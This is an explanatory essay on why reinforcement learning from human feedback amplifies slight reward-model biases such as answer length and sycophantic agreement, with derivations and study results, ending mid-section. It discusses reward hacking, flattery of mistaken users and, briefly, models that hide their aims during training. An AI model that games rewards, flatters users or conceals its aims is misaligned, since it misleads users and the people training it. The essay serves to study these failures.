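# What the amplification of small reward-model biases shows about reinforcement learning

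## What is the puzzle about small reward biases?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use it on language models that have already been trained on text, to make the models' answers more helpful and accurate. The scores often come from a second model trained on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

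Such scores are rough. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe the underlying feedback as noisy and subjective, with raters who differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Yet a slight preference in this feedback often shows up in the trained model, even though we would expect it to get lost in the noise. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that the preference data they studied leaned only slightly toward longer answers, but the trained models wrote much longer ones. Similarly, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace models' habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief to a bias in what raters choose.

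Amplification is a rise in a feature's frequency during training that is large compared with the preference that caused it. The puzzle is what amplification shows about RL. RL may pick up very small differences in reward, whatever features they are attached to. Or long answers and flattery may be easy for a language model to produce, so that a slight preference for them is enough to make them more common.

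### The training loop

A developer starts with a language model that can already answer questions. In RL terms, the model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer uses their picks to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

To get from picks to numbers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for pairwise comparisons. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

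P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a reward difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 percent chance. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the matching training loss, log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which shrinks as the reward model scores the chosen response further above the rejected one. The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

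The same formula converts a slight preference into a reward difference. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider a case where raters would normally split evenly between two responses. A fifth of the judgments come from raters under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the warmer response. The warmer response then wins 53 percent of the time, and the fitted reward difference moves from zero to log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Their figures are illustrative, and the effect of strain is a hypothesis they propose to test. The arithmetic holds for any cause, as does their point that collecting more labels averages out the independent quirks of individual raters but doesn't remove a shift that always runs in the same direction.

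With a reward model in hand, the RL stage can begin. The policy produces several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. Each sampled and scored response is a rollout. Because the level of a score means nothing by itself, the algorithm subtracts a baseline, commonly the average score of the rollouts for the same prompt. What remains is the advantage: how much better or worse than usual this response was. Lambert writes the update, the policy gradient, in this form:

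change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(response | prompt)

Here π is the policy, and the gradient is the direction to move the model's parameters to make this response more likely. The update moves them in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Several common algorithms apply one advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. The update then reinforces the whole of a high-scoring response, including its facts, tone and length, without distinguishing which of these raised the score. A feature can therefore spread without being the main reason for any single high score.

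Lambert explains that each update is noisy because it is estimated from a small set of sampled responses, and a different sample would give a different estimate. This noise does not come from the raters. Subtracting a baseline reduces the variance without changing the update's average direction.

Most RLHF also penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point. Training then maximizes

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

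Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is zero when the two match. The weight λ is the KL coefficient, and a larger λ means weaker optimization. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 in their standard runs and 0.12 when they wanted to keep the policy closer to its starting point. Lambert writes β for this weight, but Shapira and colleagues write β for its inverse, so a larger β in their formulas means stronger optimization. Lambert adds that many developers switch the penalty off in newer training for reasoning tasks.

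### One prompt, eight responses

In an invented example, the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" The starting policy gives eight responses, four long and four short, and the reward model scores them.

| Response | Length | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | long | 3.2 | +1.2 | +1.50 |
| B | long | 2.4 | +0.4 | +0.50 |
| C | long | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| D | long | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.25 |
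| E | short | 3.0 | +1.0 | +1.25 |
| F | short | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| G | short | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| H | short | 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.50 |

The initial frequency, p, is the share of the starting policy's responses that already show the feature. For length it is 4/8, or 0.5.

The reward gap, δ, is the average difference in reward between responses with the feature and responses without it, on the same prompt. The long responses average 2.1 and the short ones average 1.9, so δ is 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater choosing between two responses whose rewards differ by 0.2 would pick the higher-scoring one about 55% of the time.

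The reward spread, σ, is the standard deviation of reward among rollouts for the same prompt. The average of all eight scores is 2.0. The squared differences from that average are 1.44, 0.16, 0.04, 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0.04 and 1.44, which sum to 5.12. Dividing by eight gives 0.64, and σ is the square root of that, 0.8.

The gap is therefore a quarter of the spread, and it is hard to see in the table, where the second-best response is short and the second-worst is long. If the reward model had scored response B one σ lower, at 1.6 rather than 2.4, the gap would have disappeared.

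The last column uses the formula that *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives for a widely used family of algorithms, which subtracts the group's average from the reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Some variants leave out the division. The long responses have an average advantage of +0.125 and the short ones −0.125, a difference of 0.25, which is δ/σ again. This is why you can't tell much from a reward gap alone about how strongly training will respond. A gap of 0.2 is large when rewards for the same prompt differ by 0.1 and tiny when they differ by 5.

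Two cautions apply to δ. First, the spread of 0.8 is not all error, since some of these answers presumably explain the sky better than others, although everything besides length that affects the score is noise when measuring the effect of length. Second, the gap of 0.2 may not be due to length itself, because the longer answers may also contain more physics. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) isolates a feature by having a separate language model rewrite responses to add or remove it while changing as little else as possible, then averaging the score differences over many such pairs. This measure is better for finding out what a reward model favors. But training uses the policy's own rollouts, so the unadjusted gap determines whether long answers at first become more common.

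### Systematic bias and random noise

A reward can be wrong because of bias or noise. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write an AI judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the response, and noise.

Reward noise is random if, among responses of the same true quality, the error is unrelated to anything in the response. Egashira and colleagues produce such noise by flipping an automatic checker's verdicts on arithmetic answers with a fixed probability. A wrong answer is sometimes rewarded, but no way of writing it makes that more likely, so the policy has nothing to learn from the error.

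A systematic bias depends on a property of the response, so the policy can learn to trigger it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found an odd one in Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark when they wrote. On questions about the assistant's political opinions, it tended to score a response higher after a rewriting model had put triple spaces between the words, which any language model can do.

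Heavy random noise in rewards does surprisingly little harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas wrongful approvals that the policy can learn to trigger may stall or ruin training. In one experiment it cites, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from about 5 percent to 72 percent, compared with 76 percent with clean rewards. The explanation Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give for raters applies here too. With 40 percent of verdicts reversed, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks to a fifth (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2), but it still favors right answers, and its effect accumulates over many updates. This calculation doesn't capture the limits of that tolerance, since a different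 model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed at 30 percent. These studies also mostly concern checkers that mark answers right or wrong, which work differently from learned reward models.

A finished reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors depend on the text and are not strictly random. But some of them may depend on combinations of properties too irregular for a policy to reproduce reliably. Egashira and colleagues tested a systematic error that their policy could not in practice exploit, and it only delayed training, much as random noise does. Whether an error behaves like bias or like noise therefore depends partly on what the policy can do.

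### Two readings

On the fine-resolution reading, amplified biases are evidence that RL acts on small, consistent reward gaps in general. Random error in response B's score affects a single update, but it averages out over thousands of prompts, leaving the 0.2 difference. Resolution here means the smallest reward gap, as a fraction of the reward spread, that a training run reliably turns into changed behavior. If tiny gaps are enough to make length and flattery spread, the resolution of RL must be very fine, and there is no obvious reason for it to be fine only for those two traits.

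RL may amplify small reward biases toward longer answers or agreement with the user because the model can easily produce more of both. Neither behavior takes a skill the model lacks, and the starting policy already does both all the time. Each batch of rollouts contains many examples with and without them, and a small change in the parameters makes them more common. If so, the famous cases show only that RL acts on reward gaps tied to behavior this easy to increase. There is also a selection effect, because people notice the biases that took over a model's style, and a reward model may contain many others of the same size that never changed the model's behavior.

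Both readings fit the standard cases, but they differ on what happens when a consistent gap is attached to rare or difficult behavior. Suppose the reward model also gives an extra 0.2 on average, the same gap as for length, to answers that correctly derive the physical law behind the sky's color, and that the starting policy produces such an answer once in 200 responses. Only about one in 25 groups of eight responses will contain one, and the policy cannot produce more of them just by changing its style.

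A slow start would be consistent with both readings. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the change in a feature's frequency p scales with p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for length and about 0.005 for the derivation, so even a perfectly sensitive process would increase derivations about fifty times more slowly at first. After that, derivations should keep gaining ground, and faster as they become more common, if the fine-resolution reading is right, whereas on the easy-behavior reading they should stay near one in 200 or grow far less than the size of the gap would suggest. Experimenters can test this by adding equal bonuses to different features. When Wang, Hao and colleagues did so in eight training runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six but not in the other two, where they suspect the rewarded behavior was too rare to find in the time available.

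If small reward gaps matter for every behavior, then an advantage or disadvantage too slight to notice in any one response could still decide which kind of model training produces. Some arguments about models that hide their aims during training assume this. If small gaps matter mainly for behaviors the policy can easily adopt, the size of a gap predicts little by itself, and to forecast the result of training we also need to consider what the policy already does and how easily it could do something else.

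## How can a small reward gap produce a large change in behavior?

The optimal policy for training with a KL penalty can be calculated exactly. Compared with the starting model, it multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(reward gap/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. Since λ is usually small, a small reward gap can have a large effect.

### The end point of training

Take a single prompt. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting policy gives to response y, π(y) for the probability under the policy in training, and r(y) for the reward. Training maximizes

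Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Now define a reweighted version of the starting policy:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all responses, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for the reward gives r(y) = λ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. If we put that expression into the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π\*)

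The policy does not affect the first term. The second term is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the optimal policy.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this result as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the evidence. They add that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or responses if several tie, even when the reward is accurate and the policy has explored every option.

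For a yes/no feature, suppose that all else is equal: responses with the feature have the same distribution of rewards as responses without it, shifted up by δ. The reweighting then favors responses with the feature by an extra factor of exp(δ/λ), so

odds after training = odds before training × exp(δ/λ)

If the feature starts at p = 10 percent, its odds are 1 to 9. With λ = 0.05, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, raising p to about 45 percent. A gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55, raising p to about 86 percent.

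Small reward gaps hardly show in single comparisons. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, a 53 percent preference corresponded to a reward advantage of 0.12. With Singhal and colleagues' standard KL coefficient of 0.04, that advantage would raise a feature's frequency from 50 percent to 95 percent. With their tighter coefficient of 0.12, the frequency would rise to 73 percent.

This formula does not include the reward spread σ. Rewards for the same prompt may vary by 0.8 or by 8, but under the all-else-equal assumption this variation affects both groups alike and cancels. An ideal optimizer therefore raises the feature's frequency for any gap above zero, however small, and λ only determines the size of the increase.

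Some algorithms, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), divide advantages by σ, which changes the exponent from δ/λ to δ/(σλ). With δ = 0.2, σ = 0.8 and λ = 0.05, the exponent rises from 4 to 5, and a feature that starts at 10 percent ends at 94 percent instead of 86. GRPO recomputes σ as the policy changes, so the exponent also changes during training. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes this effect for rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, and proves that the success rate settles at a level above the starting policy's.

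### When all else is not equal

Long answers differ from short ones in more than length, so the two groups seldom have reward distributions of the same shape. Shapira and colleagues derive a result that doesn't need this assumption. With their β replaced by 1/λ, it reads

change in frequency = Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / Z

Here g is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without it, and the covariance runs over the starting policy's responses. It is positive when responses with the feature tend to have higher values of exp(r/λ). For a yes/no feature the formula becomes

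change in frequency = p(1−p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/λ) among responses with and without the feature. The factor p(1−p) is largest at 50 percent and vanishes at 0 and 100 percent. Shapira and colleagues draw a consequence for agreement with mistaken users: if the starting policy gives the same confident answer whatever the user believes, the optimization has almost nothing to amplify.

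When optimization is weak (large λ), exp(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, and the feature's frequency changes by approximately p(1−p)δ/λ. The frequency rises if responses with the feature have a higher average reward than those without it, and no other property of the reward distributions matters. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition. For example, at λ = 2, a gap of 0.2 raises a feature's frequency from 10 percent to about 10.9 percent.

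Under strong optimization, the average gap can mislead because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose the eight answers about the blue sky are the only ones available and start out equally likely, but the best short answer scores 3.3 instead of 3.0. Long answers still score 0.125 higher on average, and at λ = 1 their share rises from 50 to about 51 percent. At λ = 0.05, however, the best short answer outweighs the other seven combined, and the share of short answers rises to 88 percent. Shapira and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the direction of the change can reverse as optimization gets stronger. A measured average gap is therefore a less reliable guide to behavior late in training than early on.

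They also treat best-of-N, which means sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. No training takes place, but the method favors the same kinds of response:

change in frequency = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the response in question. This formula describes best-of-N exactly, whereas the one for RL describes an ideal limit. Because U depends only on rank, the effect of best-of-N depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of rewards. If rewards follow a bell curve and long answers lead by a quarter of σ, as in the sky example, best-of-8 raises their share from 50 to about 59 percent, and best-of-1,000 raises it to only about 69 percent. At the RL optimum with λ = 0.05, their share is 98 percent. The same reward model and the same gap can therefore make long answers slightly more common or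 nearly universal, depending on the method of optimization.

### A feature can rise without earning reward

All of these formulas require only that the feature covary with reward, so a feature that accompanies good answers will spread with them even if it doesn't cause the higher reward.

Let ω be a response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show that, for any training step, the change in the average level of any property of the text itself equals Cov(ω, property). Biologists know this as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The equation accounts for a change once we know how the probabilities moved, but it doesn't predict how they will move.

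The simplest experiment used a toy policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Each action had a hidden quality, and only quality affected the reward. Some actions also had a trait, which the researchers made more or less common among high-quality actions. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the policy came to choose actions with the trait more often when the trait was linked to high quality, and less often when it was linked to low quality. Training cannot make a trait more common if no action has it, however strongly the trait would correlate with reward.

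They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When the suggestions were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, the models ended up ignoring them. This is a weaker case of hitchhiking than the toy policy because copying earns reward for a model that is bad at arithmetic. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing.

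A third experiment tracked 15 features inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, during 20 updates on word problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The initial association predicted the direction of a feature's change but not its size. Most of the change happened by the fifth update, although accuracy kept improving after that.

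A trained model may write longer answers even if the reward model doesn't reward length itself, because length may have accompanied something else that it does reward. The relevant gap for judging how sensitive RL is to reward differences is therefore the total difference in reward between long and short answers in the policy's own rollouts, including the effect of whatever accompanies length. That gap may be much larger than the effect of length alone.

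### How the policy gets there

The optimum is a destination, and a training run may never arrive. The route is easiest to follow for a policy with a single adjustable number θ, the log-odds of showing the feature, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The average reward is a constant plus pδ. Since p changes with θ at the rate p(1−p), the gradient of the average reward is

p(1−p)δ

With the KL penalty, the gradient becomes p(1−p) × (δ − λ(θ − θ₀)), where θ₀ is the starting value of θ. It reaches zero when θ has risen by δ/λ, the same optimum as before.

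For the same gap, the gradient is 25 times smaller when the feature's frequency p is 1 percent than when it is 50 percent. A given change in θ also moves p less when p is small, which slows the rise further. Under plain gradient ascent without a penalty, this policy takes about seven times as long to go from 1 to 10 percent as from 10 to 50 percent. During training, the frequency would therefore barely rise for a long time and then climb rapidly.

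How long the slow phase lasts depends on the model of learning. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) analyzes an idealized policy that can adjust the probability of every response directly. In this model, the frequency grows at a rate proportional to p(1−p), with a single slowdown instead of two. If the algorithm gives all prompts the same weight, the log-odds rise at a constant rate, so going from 1 to 10 percent takes about as long as going from 10 to 50. A real network shares its parameters among all responses, so neither model describes it exactly.

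Heckel and colleagues add that this idealized timescale understates how much rare successes slow learning. When the success probability p is very small, a batch of M rollouts has only about an Mp chance of containing at least one success, so progress per rollout is multiplied by a further factor of p. *SPEED-RL* (2025) points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, a group of rollouts that all fail gives a gradient of exactly zero. In the two-response model of *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a GRPO policy does not change until the first group that contains both a success and a failure. Learned reward models rarely give every response the same score, so their gradients seldom vanish. But if no response in a group has the feature, the group still contains no comparison that could favor it.

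GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards, σ, helps rare behavior when the reward only marks success or failure. A success rate of 1 percent then gives a small σ, and dividing by it enlarges the update. In the analysis by Heckel and colleagues, this division reduces the disadvantage of a 1 percent success rate compared with a 50 percent one from a factor of 25 to a factor of 5. It doesn't similarly help when the reward has a small stylistic bias. Nearly all of the spread then comes from other properties of the responses, so σ stays about the same whether the stylistic feature is rare or common.

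Rare features can also lose to common ones. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) examines a policy trained with exact, noise-free gradients to choose among three actions. The policy finds the best action quickly if that action starts at 5 percent probability. If the best action starts at 1 percent and a worse one starts at 5 percent, the policy first shifts toward the worse one, and the best action becomes less likely before it recovers. The baseline rises as other good responses become more common, so a rare feature with an advantage over the starting policy may have none over the policy a few hundred steps later.

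### How many rollouts it takes to find a gap

So far the gradient has been exact, but in practice sampling noise blurs it. Out of n rollouts, about np have the feature and n(1−p) lack it. The variance of the difference between the two group averages is σ²/(np) + σ²/(n(1−p)), which simplifies to σ²/(np(1−p)). The estimated gap therefore has a standard error of

σ / √(n × p(1−p))

RL updates depend on the same ratio used to test whether a gap is statistically significant. In the one-parameter policy, each rollout changes θ by p(1−p)δ on average, with a standard deviation of about σ√(p(1−p)). Over n rollouts, the expected total change grows in proportion to n, while its standard deviation grows in proportion to √n. Dividing the expected change by its standard deviation gives δ√(np(1−p))/σ, the number of standard errors by which the gap differs from zero. When the gap is three standard errors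 from zero, the expected change in θ is therefore three times its standard deviation. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient in the same way, as the expected update divided by its standard deviation.

Setting the ratio to three gives n = 9σ²/(δ²p(1−p)). For a gap of 0.05σ, that is 14,400 rollouts at p = 50 percent and about 360,000 at 1 percent. For comparison, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 1.6 million rollouts in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, training for 200 steps with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt.

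| Initial frequency | Rollouts needed for a gap of 0.05σ | Smallest gap at three standard errors in 1.6 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14,400 | 0.005σ |
| 10% | 40,000 | 0.008σ |
| 1% | 360,000 | 0.024σ |
| 0.1% | 3.6 million | 0.074σ |
| 0.01% | 36 million | 0.23σ |

The table treats p as fixed, so it describes the early phase, before a feature has become much more or less common. The threshold of three standard errors is a convention. A gap of one standard error still pushes the feature in the expected direction in about 84 percent of runs, so smaller gaps can matter, but their effect is less reliable. Small experiments can detect only larger gaps. The arithmetic runs by Soubki and colleagues used 12,800 rollouts each, so the smallest detectable gap was about 0.05σ, even for a feature at 50 percent.

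The smallest detectable reward gap in a training run therefore depends on how common the feature is. In the run by Cheng and colleagues, it is about 50 times larger for a feature that appears in 0.01 percent of responses than for one that appears in 50 percent. This makes the two readings of amplification harder to tell apart, because even a process that responded to every consistent gap would amplify common features such as length and flattery first and most reliably, as the easy-behavior reading predicts.

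The derivations about the sky's color, which appear in one response in 200 and have a reward gap of a quarter of σ, take about 29,000 rollouts to detect at three standard errors. If they failed to spread in 1.6 million rollouts, sampling noise would be a poor explanation, provided that the assumptions behind the formula hold.

### The assumptions behind the count

The formula treats rollouts as independent, but rollouts for the same prompt are not quite independent because they share whatever is peculiar to that prompt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for clustered raters, which divides the sample size by 1 + (k−1)ρ, where k is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With 16 rollouts per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.5, so the number of rollouts needed rises from 14,400 to 36,000. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) finds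 a similar effect in gradients. For a fixed number of rollouts, eight responses to each prompt give a noisier gradient than one response to each of eight times as many prompts. GRPO adds further dependence by standardizing each score against its group. Even so, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the variance for each prompt still falls in proportion to the number of rollouts under mild conditions. Dependence between rollouts therefore increases the number needed by a modest factor but doesn't change the argument.

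Gradients are noisy enough for this difficulty to appear in practice. *GradAlign* (2026) measured how similar the gradients from different problems were, then repeated the measurement with fresh samples. The correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, and rose to 0.79 with 512.

The formula also assumes that the gap has the same sign on every prompt. Real gaps vary, and Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favored agreement with the user on only 30 to 40 percent of their test prompts. If a policy changes its behavior on all prompts at once, gaps of opposite sign cancel and the average gap determines the direction of the change. Variation between prompts also adds noise. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5σ across prompts, detecting an average gap of 0.05σ at three standard errors takes at least 900 different prompts, and extra rollouts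 on the same prompts do not reduce that number. A policy that can tell the prompts apart may instead learn to show the feature only where it raises the reward, but then it has fewer examples of each case to learn from.

The exponential formula assumes that training runs to convergence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common algorithms only approximate the objective behind it, and most runs stop when the budget runs out or the developer decides to end them. In the idealized model of Heckel and colleagues, the formula still applies to a run that stops early, but with a larger λ. Each step in this model maximizes advantage minus a penalty, with weight κ, for moving away from the previous policy. With equal weights for all prompts, every step multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/κ), apart from normalization. After T steps the total factor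 is exp(Tr/κ), which is exactly the factor at the optimum for λ = κ/T, so each further step lowers the effective λ. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance. If developers switch the penalty off, the length of the run plays the role of λ, and small gaps have more effect the longer training lasts.

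The most important assumption is that all rollouts push the weights in one shared direction, because otherwise evidence from a question about the sky could not add to evidence from a question about taxes. In a simplified model by Cheng and colleagues, a change in strategy on one prompt carries over to another in proportion to the overlap between the network's internal representations of the two. Their run drew on 48,000 mathematics problems, so each came up about twice and received some 34 rollouts. If the model had to learn about each problem from that problem's rollouts alone, the smallest detectable gap for a feature at 50 percent would be about 1σ. With complete sharing it is 0.005σ, more than 200 times smaller.

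The effect of a small reward gap probably depends a great deal on which feature it favors. A policy can lengthen its answers by making the end of a response slightly less likely at every point, and that one adjustment works on nearly any prompt. Correct derivations have no such common adjustment, because each topic calls for different knowledge. Updates from a gap that favors length can therefore add up over the whole training run, whereas updates from an equal gap that favors correct derivations may add up only over the few prompts where the same physics applies. Part of what makes a behavior easy to learn is that a single change in the weights produces it across prompts, so ease directly affects how much the updates add up.

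Carryover can also harm performance on other tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' account, training strengthens the strategies that the training problems favor and can suppress those that another task needs. The effect also depends on the starting model. When they trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

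Uncommon behavior can still spread. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question from the Qwen model before training and 16 after. About 13 percent of the trained model's responses used an approach that was missing from the original model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 original responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained ones used a binary search. The original model may still have been able to produce the missing approaches, since an approach with a frequency of 5 percent would be absent from 16 responses 44 percent of the time. This run also rewarded correct answers, so the reward gap between a working approach and a failing one can be far larger than 0.05σ.

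## What happened with answer length?

Answer length is the best-measured case of amplification. Earlier researchers noticed that RLHF makes models wordier, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the RL algorithm. Singhal and colleagues traced the increase in length from the raters' choices to the finished model.

They used three collections of preference data. WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between two answers to an open-ended question. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of technical answers from the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair and was instructed to make one unhelpful. For each collection, they trained a reward model from Llama-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They then trained a policy of the same size with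 proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RL, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
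| Average length after RL, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |

In the WebGPT comparisons, the longer answer won 55.7 percent of the time, slightly more than chance. The reward model picked the winner 61.5 percent of the time, only a little better than always picking the longer answer. But when it scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with their length. Much of the amplification therefore happened before RL began, while the reward model was learning from the comparisons. PPO then more than doubled the average answer length.

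The bias toward long answers in each dataset poorly predicted how much answers grew. RLCD favors long answers most and WebGPT least, yet WebGPT's answers grew the most. The growth follows the order of the correlations in the third row, but there are only three cases, and Stack's answers had little room to grow under a 256-token limit.

To see why reward models rely so heavily on length, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the two scores stayed close, so the model had learned little about them. When it did rank a pair confidently, it usually gave the longer answer the higher score, both when that matched the preference label and when it didn't.

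The WebGPT policy also seems to have learned to put off stopping, without aiming for any particular length. Singhal and colleagues cut off its training rollouts at 156 tokens. When they later allowed 256 tokens, its answers averaged 230.

### How much of the reward gain came from length?

Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers from before and after RL by length, in bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin, they subtracted the average reward of the old answers from that of the new ones. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result estimates how much the reward would have risen if the lengths had stayed the same.

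On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 at a fixed length, so length accounted for 98 percent of the gain. At a fixed length, the gain fell from 0.94 to 0.25 on RLCD and from 0.89 to 0.48 on Stack.

The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks, because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones, which left little to compare in most length bins. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with their tighter KL coefficient of 0.12, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The total gain was then 0.20, of which 0.03, or 15 percent, remained when answers of similar length were compared. The method also counts the effect of anything that varies with length as an effect of length.

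### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues next threw out the learned reward and trained a policy on length alone. With a target length L, the reward was

1 − |length/L − 1|

The length-based reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, then compared each trained policy with the starting policy on 500 prompts.

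On WebGPT, the annotators preferred the policy trained on length 56 percent of the time and the policy trained on the learned reward 58 percent of the time. Length scored 59 percent to the learned reward's 58 on Stack, and 64 to 63 on RLCD. With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so differences of 1 or 2 points don't show that either reward was better.

Even if the annotators also like long answers, that cannot be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT policy, the picks averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons. The policy trained with length as its only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. When trained without the KL penalty, it averaged 167 tokens and won 53 percent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetition and padding, which the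 starting policy seldom produced, and so steers the policy toward more descriptive answers. If so, rewarding length alone also improved features that accompany length, much like the hitchhiking traits that Soubki and colleagues describe.

### Attempts to hold length down

Several changes to the PPO stage kept WebGPT answers well below the 230 tokens that standard PPO produced. Standardizing the rewards gave 128 tokens, and replacing overlong rollouts with other samples gave 127. The simulated annotators rated both policies about level with standard PPO, with win rates of 49 and 48 percent, so the extra hundred tokens in standard PPO's answers added almost nothing that the annotators valued. But none of the changes brought the average length below that of the starting policy, and all of them lowered the final reward. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length penalty, the reward did not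 rise during training on WebGPT and Stack.

Changes to the preference data had larger but less consistent effects. One change balanced the data by removing pairs until, at every difference in length, the longer answer won as often as it lost. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before RL, and the annotators preferred them to those of standard PPO 57 percent of the time. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing, and answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6 percent of the time, and Singhal and colleagues give no results for a policy trained on it.

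They also tried adding artificial pairs that ranked an answer to the prompt above an answer to a different prompt. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation with length, to 0.35, without lowering accuracy. The policy's answers averaged 139 tokens, and the annotators judged them as good as standard PPO's. On RLCD, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43, but answers grew from 94 tokens in the standard run to 112, so a weaker correlation doesn't guarantee shorter answers.

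### Why did length take more than its share?

A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variance in reward among answers to the same prompt (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Yet length accounted for nearly all of the gain on WebGPT.

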